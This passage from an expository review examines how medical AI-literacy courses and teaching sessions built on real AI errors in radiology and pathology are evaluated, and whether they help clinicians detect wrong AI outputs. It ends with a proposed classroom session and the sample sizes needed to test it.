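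RSNA offers an online certificate course with six modules of lectures and quizzes. AuntMinnie's *AI certificate program increases knowledge among radiology residents* reports on 42 residents from two programmes who took it over four months. The article doesn't say how many hours the course took or whether the lectures included AI errors.

A third course was a 90-minute recorded online workshop for general practitioners and internists. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes four modules covering AI in diagnosis, treatment and triage, as well as ethics, privacy and account setup. The teacher told physicians to examine AI answers and the reasoning behind them before accepting them, which resembles the warning that control groups received in the AutoCAMS experiments. The article describes no practice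 with wrong answers.

### What the evaluations measured

Course evaluations can measure whether participants liked the course, how confident they feel, what they know, what they do when they work with AI, and what happens to their patients. The table groups the results of the three courses by these five types of outcome.

| Outcome | Groningen course | RSNA certificate | Course for GPs and internists |
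|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 9 of 12 would highly recommend it | 24 of 42 wanted further certification | More physicians rated AI training as highly beneficial |
| Self-rated confidence | Rose from 3.25 to 6.5 out of 10 | 31 of 42 felt more familiar with AI | More felt confident about using AI with patients |
| Tested knowledge of AI | Not measured | Rose from 37% to 73% | Not measured |
| Behaviour with AI | Not measured | Not measured | Case scores of 56.9% before, without AI, and 77.6% after, with AI |
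| Patient outcomes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The Groningen participants gave both confidence ratings after the course, so the "before" rating is what they remembered or assumed. Someone who has just learned how much there is to know may underestimate how confident she used to be. Answers to narrower questions were more modest, with only five of the 12 participants agreeing that the course had made them more confident about evaluating new AI projects and six expecting it to influence their work as radiologists. Van Kooten and colleagues acknowledge that they needed an objective test.

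Scores nearly doubled in the RSNA course. But Mark Finkelstein of NYU Langone, who led the evaluation, and his colleagues called for research on how long the knowledge lasts and whether it becomes practical skill.

Two reviews suggest that few course evaluations measure behaviour, but no review seems to have counted them. Qunaibi and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 27 studies on health workers' trust in AI, none of which tested an intervention by measuring the same people before and after it. Most used interviews, focus groups or one-off questionnaires. Sánchez's review, which covers clinical reasoning rather than courses, adds only the first Lahore trial.

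### Better scores after a course, with ChatGPT

The study of general practitioners and internists is large for this field, with 326 physicians from 39 countries, nearly all without earlier training in AI. They answered multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, took the course, and then answered a second set of similar questions. About half started with each set, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the result.

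The average score rose by 20.7 percentage points, and the number of physicians who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 21 to 191. General practitioners gained more than internists (23.7 points against 13.7), though they had started lower. The test took about two minutes longer than before.

Qunaibi and colleagues allowed physicians to use ChatGPT only in the second test, so the gain combines the effects of the course and ChatGPT, and perhaps some benefit from having taken a similar test before. The researchers accept that their design cannot isolate the effect of the course, but they think ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain, because access to GPT-4 without training barely improved physicians' scores in the earlier trial.

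That comparison is weak. The earlier trial scored diagnostic reasoning, while this test used multiple-choice questions, which a physician could presumably give to ChatGPT almost word for word. The researchers had chosen a GPT model partly because such models do well on medical exam-style questions. If ChatGPT alone would have scored 85% on this test (an invented figure), a physician who copied all its answers would have passed without learning anything from the course.

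A waiting list would have separated the two effects. Half of the physicians could have taken the second test, with ChatGPT, before the course instead of after it, and the difference between the halves would show what the course added. The researchers rejected a control group because they expected physicians to drop out if they had to take long tests without getting the course, but everyone on a waiting list eventually gets the course. Dropout was already high, with only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians finishing the study, and those who did were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

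Even with a control group, this test would be a poor measure of error detection. The article describes no planted errors and doesn't report separate results for questions that ChatGPT got wrong. When an AI is usually right and more accurate than its users, people can raise their scores just by following it more often. A course that made physicians less careful could therefore look like a success. These physicians did come to trust AI more. The share who believed it was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. Whether their beliefs became more accurate depends on how often ChatGPT was right on cases like theirs.

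### Asking trainees to find the errors

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which experienced general practitioners checked GPT-4o's answers and explanations for the 386 questions of a Chinese examination in general medicine. They found 87 hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). In 74 cases the answer was wrong, and in the other 13 the answer was right but the explanation was flawed.

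The researchers then showed equal numbers of correct responses and hallucinations to general practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals. The trainees labelled each one "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". The researchers analysed 137 of the 142 completed questionnaires.

The trainees' average accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% they would have got by accepting every response. The article counts accepting a correct response as a hit. Under the definitions used earlier, where a hit is rejecting a wrong response, the median hit rate was 26% and the median false-alarm rate was 14%, so trainees accepted about three-quarters of the wrong responses. Their sensitivity (d') was only 0.39, compared with 1.12 for the untrained users in the worked example.

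At GPT-4o's real error rate, such weak detection could do more harm than good. Out of 1,000 responses, about 800 would be right and 200 wrong. If the trainees' rejection rates stayed the same, they would reject 52 of the wrong responses and 112 of the right ones. Trainees who replaced each rejected response with their own guess would often discard a correct answer, though rejections that only led them to look up the answer would do no harm.

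Both the trainees and GPT-4o did worst on questions about professional practice, which presented clinical cases. By the experts' count, GPT-4o got 44% of these questions right, compared with about 80% overall. A physician who leaves a course believing that AI is right more than 80% of the time might therefore trust it too much on the questions that resemble her work.

Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, found similar performance with an older model, GPT-3.5. They gave 148 final-year medical students ten of its answers, five of them wrong, and 56% of students judged the typical answer correctly. When asked which earlier teaching had helped, students mainly credited pathology and interactive case-based sessions. This fits the evidence from radiology residents that people need medical knowledge to recognize a wrong output,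 though students may not know what helped them.

Neither study tested a course, so neither can show that training improves detection. *Integrating AI into clinical education* found that trainees who used AI frequently judged the responses more strictly, but stricter trainees may only have been more suspicious rather than better at detection. The article also contradicts itself about trainees who thought they understood AI better. They were stricter according to the abstract but more lenient according to the results section.

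The test itself would still be useful for evaluating a course. It mixes correct outputs with real AI errors, and teachers could give it to two randomly assigned groups after different kinds of training. But trainees would probably do better on the test than at work, where nobody asks them to decide whether each answer is right.

Professional exams could include a similar test. The British radiology curriculum has expected trainees to be able to appraise AI critically since 2021, but, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment*, no exam checks whether they can. The article suggests that the final fellowship exam, in which candidates report on 25 X-rays, could show them an AI's interpretation of each image, with some interpretations deliberately wrong. If examiners did this, they should score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

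### Nurses who had taken a course on AI governance

In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026), Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues studied nurses' behaviour during ordinary work at a Romanian university hospital. The hospital uses software that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts nurses when someone may be deteriorating. The researchers audited ten alerts for each of 87 nurses, 37 of whom had taken a course of at least four hours on the EU's AI Act, data protection and the hospital's AI policy.

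Nurses passed the audit only if they met five requirements every time. They had to record that a person had checked the AI's output, note the software version and, when the alert changed the patient's care, note that they had told the patient about the AI's role. They also had to report implausible outputs and keep patient data out of unapproved AI tools. Of the trained nurses, 70.3% passed, compared with 36.0% of the others (odds ratio 4.2).

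The nurses were not randomly assigned to training, and the two groups differed in other ways. For example, 86% of the trained nurses had a university degree in nursing, compared with 50% of the others. After the researchers weighted the data to make the groups more alike, the odds ratio fell to 2.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 4.90), which is consistent with the course having helped a great deal or not at all.

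In another analysis, the researchers also adjusted for nurses' scores on a test of AI law and hospital rules. The odds ratio for training then fell to 0.74, again with a wide interval. Tănase and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from this that the training was useless. If a course works by teaching nurses the rules, comparing trained and untrained nurses who know the rules equally well removes that effect from the estimate.

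Nurses who scored higher on the legal test were much more likely to pass the audit, but the two covered much of the same material. A nurse who knows that she must record the software version is more likely to do so, but that doesn't show whether she can tell a false alert from a real one.

The audit came closest to measuring error detection when it checked whether nurses reported implausible outputs, as they were required to do. Of the 61 nurses who had received at least one such output, 38 reported every one. The measure leaves out patients whose deterioration the software missed, because the researchers selected cases from the log of alerts. An output also counted as implausible if the nurse's own note said it didn't fit the patient's condition, which means the nurse had already noticed the problem. And a note that someone checked an output doesn't show how carefully they did so.

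### Why knowledge and confidence are poor substitutes

A physician who knows that language models hallucinate still has to work out which of their statements are false. If an AI recommends doses for two drugs and one is wrong, she has to know the usual doses or be willing to spend the time looking them up. A test on how AI works measures neither her knowledge of the drugs nor her willingness to check. Morewedge and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing a bias and avoiding it when they tested a training video.

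Confidence is harder still to interpret because course evaluations use the word for different things. If an evaluation reports only a general rise in confidence, readers can't tell whether residents feel surer that they understand AI, that they can overrule it, or that it is usually right. Feeling able to overrule the AI might help residents act on their doubts, but believing it is usually right might stop them from having those doubts at all.

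Surveys of awareness have a similar weakness. *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* reports that awareness of one kind of hallucination was associated with greater confidence in diagnosis. Both measures came from a survey, so the more aware and confident respondents may have been no better than others at noticing an actual hallucination.

Teaching people a list of error types may not be enough either. According to the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, even expert evaluators in one study agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination and how dangerous it was. The review recommends teaching clinical reasoning and judgment about the consequences of an error. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, offer a framework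 for checking AI answers one claim at a time. This is closer to the skill clinicians need than a lecture on how AI works. Researchers could test the framework by giving students answers with a known number of false claims.

### What else the courses are for

Course designers can fairly reply that catching errors is only one of their aims. Van Kooten and colleagues suggest that assessments could use a list of six competencies for physicians: basic knowledge, critical appraisal, making medical decisions with AI, operating the tools, talking to patients about them, and awareness of unintended consequences. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with German trainees in general practice, adds data protection and ethical decision-making.

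In the Romanian audit, six of the 87 nurses had put identifiable patient data into AI tools that the hospital had not approved, and the hospital had to report two of these breaches to the national data protection authority. A nurse who is excellent at spotting false alerts could still do this. Teaching nurses the rules is the obvious remedy, and failure-case training would not replace it.

Courses may also help clinicians start using tools that would benefit their patients. Qunaibi and colleagues worry that professionals who don't trust AI will ignore good advice, as Agarwal's radiologists did to some extent. Designers with this aim might still show clinicians some failures. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatric care and education*, a study from Singapore, suggests that preparing staff for invalid outputs could keep a bad experience from putting them off AI altogether. This is plausible,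 since the early failure in AutoCAMS made a later one less damaging to trust. However, the Singapore researchers interviewed clinicians and did not test the idea.

These aims justify measuring other outcomes as well, such as data breaches or how well clinicians explain AI to patients, but those outcomes aren't evidence that clinicians can detect AI errors. A course meant only to teach the law needs only a test of legal knowledge, perhaps with an audit. If a course's designers also say that it prepares clinicians to supervise an AI, they should test whether graduates can tell the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Sessions built on collected AI errors would need the same test.

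### What the EU's AI Act requires

Many hospitals in the EU now have a legal reason to offer AI-literacy courses. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking account of staff members' training and how they will use the systems. It doesn't require a minimum number of hours, an exam, or evidence that training improves decisions or reduces errors.

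The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Tănase and colleagues explain, this postponed hospitals' duties for high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. These duties include assigning human oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support. Their article, published after the amendment, still describes AI literacy as a duty of organizations that use AI. It doesn't discuss whether the amendment also changed the wording of Article 4, so a hospital should check the current text.

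## Teaching sessions built on real AI errors in radiology and pathology

Radiology departments already have much of what they need to teach from AI errors. They have archives of cases with known outcomes, regular meetings about mistakes, and software that finds reports that conflict with the AI's output. But no department seems to have measured whether clinicians who attend a session on AI errors get better at catching new ones.

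### Collections of AI errors

The chest X-ray collection by Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, described at the start, was published as an article that any teacher can use. An independent consultant radiologist reviewed the AI's false marks and named the likely cause of each. The team did not test the collection on learners.

*Building IQ for AI* (Ho, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a conference exhibit from the University of Washington, describes errors in two AI tools for CT scans. One tool looks for blood clots in the lungs. It raised false alarms over mucus plugs, patient movement and badly timed contrast dye, and it missed clots that completely or almost completely blocked a vessel. These misses are worth teaching because radiologists might expect software to miss only small clots. The other tool looks for tears in the wall of the aorta. The exhibit lists the cause of its misses as unclear,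 so a teacher could show residents a miss but couldn't tell them what to look for next time.

The exhibit also covers failures outside the algorithm. Sometimes the hospital never sent the scan to the software, or the result wasn't ready when the radiologist read the scan. Residents should learn to check that the AI has analysed a scan before they treat a lack of marks as reassuring. Ho and colleagues intended their list partly for resident education, but they report no effect on residents.

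Other ideas are still proposals. Alexandra Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests that hospitals add libraries of AI misreadings to their teaching files. In her example, residents review head scans that the AI flagged for bleeding and explain why they agree or disagree. Residents would probably see both correct and false flags, which is an advantage, but they wouldn't see the bleeds the AI missed.

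In Britain, a draft from the Royal College of Radiologists would require vendors to explain their software's limitations with clinical examples, as part of training before a hospital starts using it. This would give teachers some cases before the hospital had collected its own, though vendors might prefer to show the software's more excusable errors.

### Meetings about disagreements

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that teachers and residents examine cases in which the AI disagreed with an expert. Residents would explain why they would accept or override the AI and log their reasons. The review covers publications up to July 2026 and describes this approach as proposed but not evaluated in a randomized trial.

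Hospitals could discuss AI errors in meetings they already hold. According to RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe*, 97% of British hospitals have meetings where radiologists discuss anonymized errors. Evaluations of such meetings have concerned human errors, and some relied on surveys. In *Peer learning in emergency radiology*, for example, radiologists gave better ratings for learning and performance after six months. Error rates are a more useful measure. AuntMinnie's *Discussion of on-call mistakes helps residents* describes how a University of Chicago team presented the patterns in 322 misread children's scans to residents, then tracked the residents' error rate for eight months. Departments could also track error rates after a meeting about AI errors.

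Software can find cases where an AI and a radiologist disagree, but most of them may be poor teaching material. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI disagreed with the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals. An outside radiologist reviewed all 5,289 in under five hours, an average of about three seconds each, and found 47 with a clinically relevant finding that had been left out of the report. Those 47 would make good lessons about human error. Most of the others came from AI mistakes, trivial differences or vague wording in the report. The AI mistakes probably have little to teach, because a radiologist could dismiss them so quickly.

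Residents could also draw opposite conclusions about AI depending on which disagreements they review. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the report on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed these disagreements sided with the report in all but two. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 67% of its 838 disagreements with junior residents and 55% of its 319 disagreements with consultants. A meeting about the lung scans might persuade residents to ignore the AI, while one about the mammograms might persuade them to follow it. Either approach could suit the tool and readers in that particular study, but neither would help residents tell which outputs are wrong.

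Disagreement meetings also leave out the cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed, which are the cases in which radiologists most needed to doubt the AI. Departments can find these only by working backwards from later diagnoses, as Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues did with X-rays taken up to six years before a patient's lung cancer was diagnosed.

### Three imaging errors and how to recognize them

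In an example from Hodder, an AI marks a dense area on a chest X-ray as an infection, but the radiologist recognizes scarring from surgery. The cue is in the patient's history and earlier X-rays rather than in the image itself. If the same patch was there a year ago, it is unlikely to be a new pneumonia. Comparing earlier scans would also help if software mistook an old surgical change on a head scan for fresh bleeding. Residents should look for both the scar and any change since the earlier images, because a patient can develop a new infection next to an old scar.

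**A normal shadow read as a nodule.** A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one image, so normal structures can overlap and look like a lump. In the collection by Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, the AI mistook the shadow of a shoulder blade for a nodule, as it did the nipple shadows and blood vessels mentioned earlier. Residents can check whether the edge of the supposed nodule continues as the outline of a normal structure, and look at a side view if there is one. According to *Navigating the Spectrum*, most AI tools for chest X-rays analyse only the front view, so the radiologist may have information that the software lacked.

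A good lesson would pair the false shoulder-blade mark with another case from the same collection. In that case, the AI marked a possible nodule behind the shoulder blade and ribs of an 85-year-old man, but the radiologist reported the X-ray as normal. Six months later, an X-ray with the shoulder blade out of the way showed the nodule more clearly, and a CT scan led to a diagnosis of stage 3b lung cancer. A resident who had learned to dismiss every mark near a shoulder blade would have missed it too. Residents could instead learn from the two cases that the shoulder blade makes such a mark uncertain, and that a repeat X-ray with the shoulder blade clear of the lung may settle the question.

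*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives the example of a busy radiologist who sees no AI marks on a mammogram and quickly signs it off as negative. The AI has missed a small mass with spiky edges. The edges suggest cancer, but they help only a radiologist who is already looking at that spot.

When the AI marks something falsely, the radiologist can check that spot, but an unmarked image gives her nowhere specific to look, so she has to search all of it as if the AI were not there. Teachers should have residents practise this search on normal images as well as missed cancers, because residents will learn to expect a tumour if every unmarked image in a session hides one.

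Error collections can still help by showing where to search. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues say cancers are easily missed at the tops of the lungs, beside the heart and at the roots of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope describes an AI that missed bleeding on head scans in 53 cases, including 27 subdural and 15 small subarachnoid bleeds, both of which lie around the surface of the brain. A resident using that tool could make a habit of checking the brain's entire surface on every scan the AI doesn't flag.

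A review of 1,936 head scans with an older AI suggests that unflagged bleeds deserve this attention. Wismüller (2022) found that radiologists had missed 2.5% of the bleeds the AI had not flagged and 0.52% of those it had. But the radiologists missed only six bleeds in all, and the unflagged ones may have been harder to see.

### Residents who resisted only the large errors

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, measured how much an AI helped residents and how well they resisted its errors. Eight radiology residents at an Italian hospital scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, giving each of six lung regions up to three points for a total of 0 to 18. They had no AI for 50 of the X-rays, could ask for the AI's score for another 50, and saw it automatically for the other 50.

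The AI made the residents' scores more accurate and more consistent. A standard measure of agreement between residents rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.813 when the AI's score was always on the screen. When residents could choose whether to use the AI, they asked for its help in 70% of cases.

Five experts agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable. When the AI was off by two to three points, residents mostly followed it, and their own errors grew by about one point for each extra point of AI error. When it was off by more than three, their errors stopped growing. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but the residents' errors on those X-rays still averaged 2.75 to 2.88 points, above the experts' limit.

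The residents might have made some of those errors without the AI, since an X-ray that misleads an AI may also be hard for a resident. The experiment can't show how many, because the residents read each X-ray in only one of the three conditions. All the residents had also seen examples of the AI's output beforehand, so there was no untrained comparison group. The results can still help in choosing cases. Since residents already resisted the largest errors to some extent, a session should concentrate on moderate errors that look plausible.

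Working with an AI does not necessarily teach residents to read better without it. In an experiment published in 2023, eight radiology residents first read 150 chest X-rays unaided. Half of them then read 200 more with an AI as a second reader, while the others read the same 200 alone. Residents found 53% of the abnormalities with the AI and 43% without it. But when everyone read a final 150 X-rays unaided, those who had used the AI found 44% and the others found 46%.

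Newer trials have had better results when AI was part of a structured course. Li and colleagues describe one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored an average of 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a larger trial on thyroid ultrasound, residents who trained with AI for 18 months became more accurate than those with conventional training. These trials suggest that AI can help teach image reading, but they do not show that residents learned to catch AI errors. Li and colleagues want future trials to measure both skills, by testing residents without AI and counting how often they correctly override it.

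### Pathologists and missed carcinomas

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) examines cancers missed on microscope slides. Eight French pathologists reviewed 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. They classified each slide as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that may become cancer), or invasive carcinoma. The AI gave a classification, a confidence score labelled high or low, and a map of the areas that influenced its classification.

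The AI helped overall. The eight pathologists each judged 39 carcinoma slides per round, making 312 judgments in total each time. They missed the carcinoma 35 times with the AI and, judging from their published sensitivity, about 54 times without it.

The AI was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses. These 19 involved six slides, and the AI had labelled its classification of each as low-confidence. The researchers overstate the AI's role when they call these errors induced by it, because the same pathologist had recognized the carcinoma without the AI in only five of the 19. Some of those five may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists don't always give the same slide the same diagnosis twice.

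In another 15 misses, the AI correctly identified a carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and chose high-grade dysplasia. The pathologists therefore rejected correct advice about three times as often as they gave up a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice. A session that only made them more suspicious of the AI could have led them to reject correct advice even more often. Errors from following the AI could be more serious, though. Some less experienced pathologists accepted a classification of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, while the specialists who missed these carcinomas at least chose high-grade dysplasia.

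The pathologists could have taken the low-confidence label as a warning of a missed cancer, but a chest X-ray without marks gives no such warning. Some of the six slides also had visible problems, such as crushed tissue or a cut at an awkward angle, and one showed a carcinoma beneath a normal surface. Trainees could practise treating such features, together with low confidence, as reasons to look again or ask a colleague.

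The participants had received a video tutorial and a written guide, but the researchers conclude that such explanations are not enough for less experienced pathologists. They recommend a more prominent warning, such as a pop-up, when the AI has low confidence. They also recommend teaching trainees the limitations of AI early and following young pathologists into their first years of practice. These recommendations are reasonable, but they are based on a handful of errors, and the study did not test any training.

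### One session from start to finish

Suppose a department has an hour with 12 residents and 20 old chest X-rays. The AI was wrong on six of them, making three false marks and missing three tumours. The other 14 include normal images without marks and images with correct marks. Some of those correct marks are close to structures that often cause false ones. The teacher starts by giving the software's real error rate and explaining that she chose many of the cases because the AI got them wrong.

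1. **Unaided read.** The residents write down their findings before they see the AI's output. Pesapane and others recommend this on expert opinion. Research on error-management training supports it indirectly, since people there learned from errors they had made themselves.

2. **AI output.** The teacher shows the AI's output, whether right or wrong. Mixing the two has some experimental support, because the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned from a mixture when to trust an AI. They were judging coloured dots, however, not X-rays.

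3. **Final read.** The residents keep or change their answers and give a reason. Asking for reasons rests on expert opinion, but they can be informative. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes changed a mammogram's category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

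4. **Reveal.** The teacher shows the later scan or biopsy result straight away. This step has the best experimental support, since people in the AutoCAMS experiments and the traffic-light study also found out when the aid had been wrong. Those experiments did not isolate the effect of the feedback, and none of them involved clinicians.

5. **Discussion of the cue.** The residents work out what should have made them doubt the AI. If it missed a tumour, they go back over their search and find the point at which they should have looked there. Li and colleagues and Hodder recommend this kind of discussion on expert opinion. The nearest experiments, in which crowdworkers received descriptions of an AI's weaknesses, had mixed results.

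6. **Unannounced test.** Some weeks later, the residents read new X-rays with mostly correct AI outputs, without knowing that they are being tested. The department could insert these into their normal work. The reasons for this step come from experiments on rare targets and fading effects, but nobody has used such a test to evaluate a session on AI errors.

Reading a case before seeing the AI's advice may protect residents less than supporters of the practice hope. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment that Pesapane himself led, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. His team made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading. The two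 rates are not strictly comparable, because some radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake alone. Still, the small difference gives little reason to expect much protection from reading first.

Keeping the unaided read in the session also lets the teacher distinguish a resident whom the AI misled from one who had already missed the tumour without it. The misled resident needs practice in holding on to a correct answer, while the other needs to learn to see the tumour.

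The final test should begin with a run of correct outputs, as Dratsch's experiment did, so that residents have time to start trusting the AI again. It also has to use new cases. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues decided against retesting their pathologists partly because the pathologists might have remembered the slides they had got wrong.

A single department could run this test but would have too few residents to prove much. Suppose each resident reads 100 X-rays and the AI is wrong on ten. Under the assumptions used earlier for a trial with clinicians, researchers would need about 47 residents who attended the session and 47 who only received a warning to detect a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of wrong outputs they accept. A department with 12 residents would have to work with several others and use the same cases, warning and scoring.
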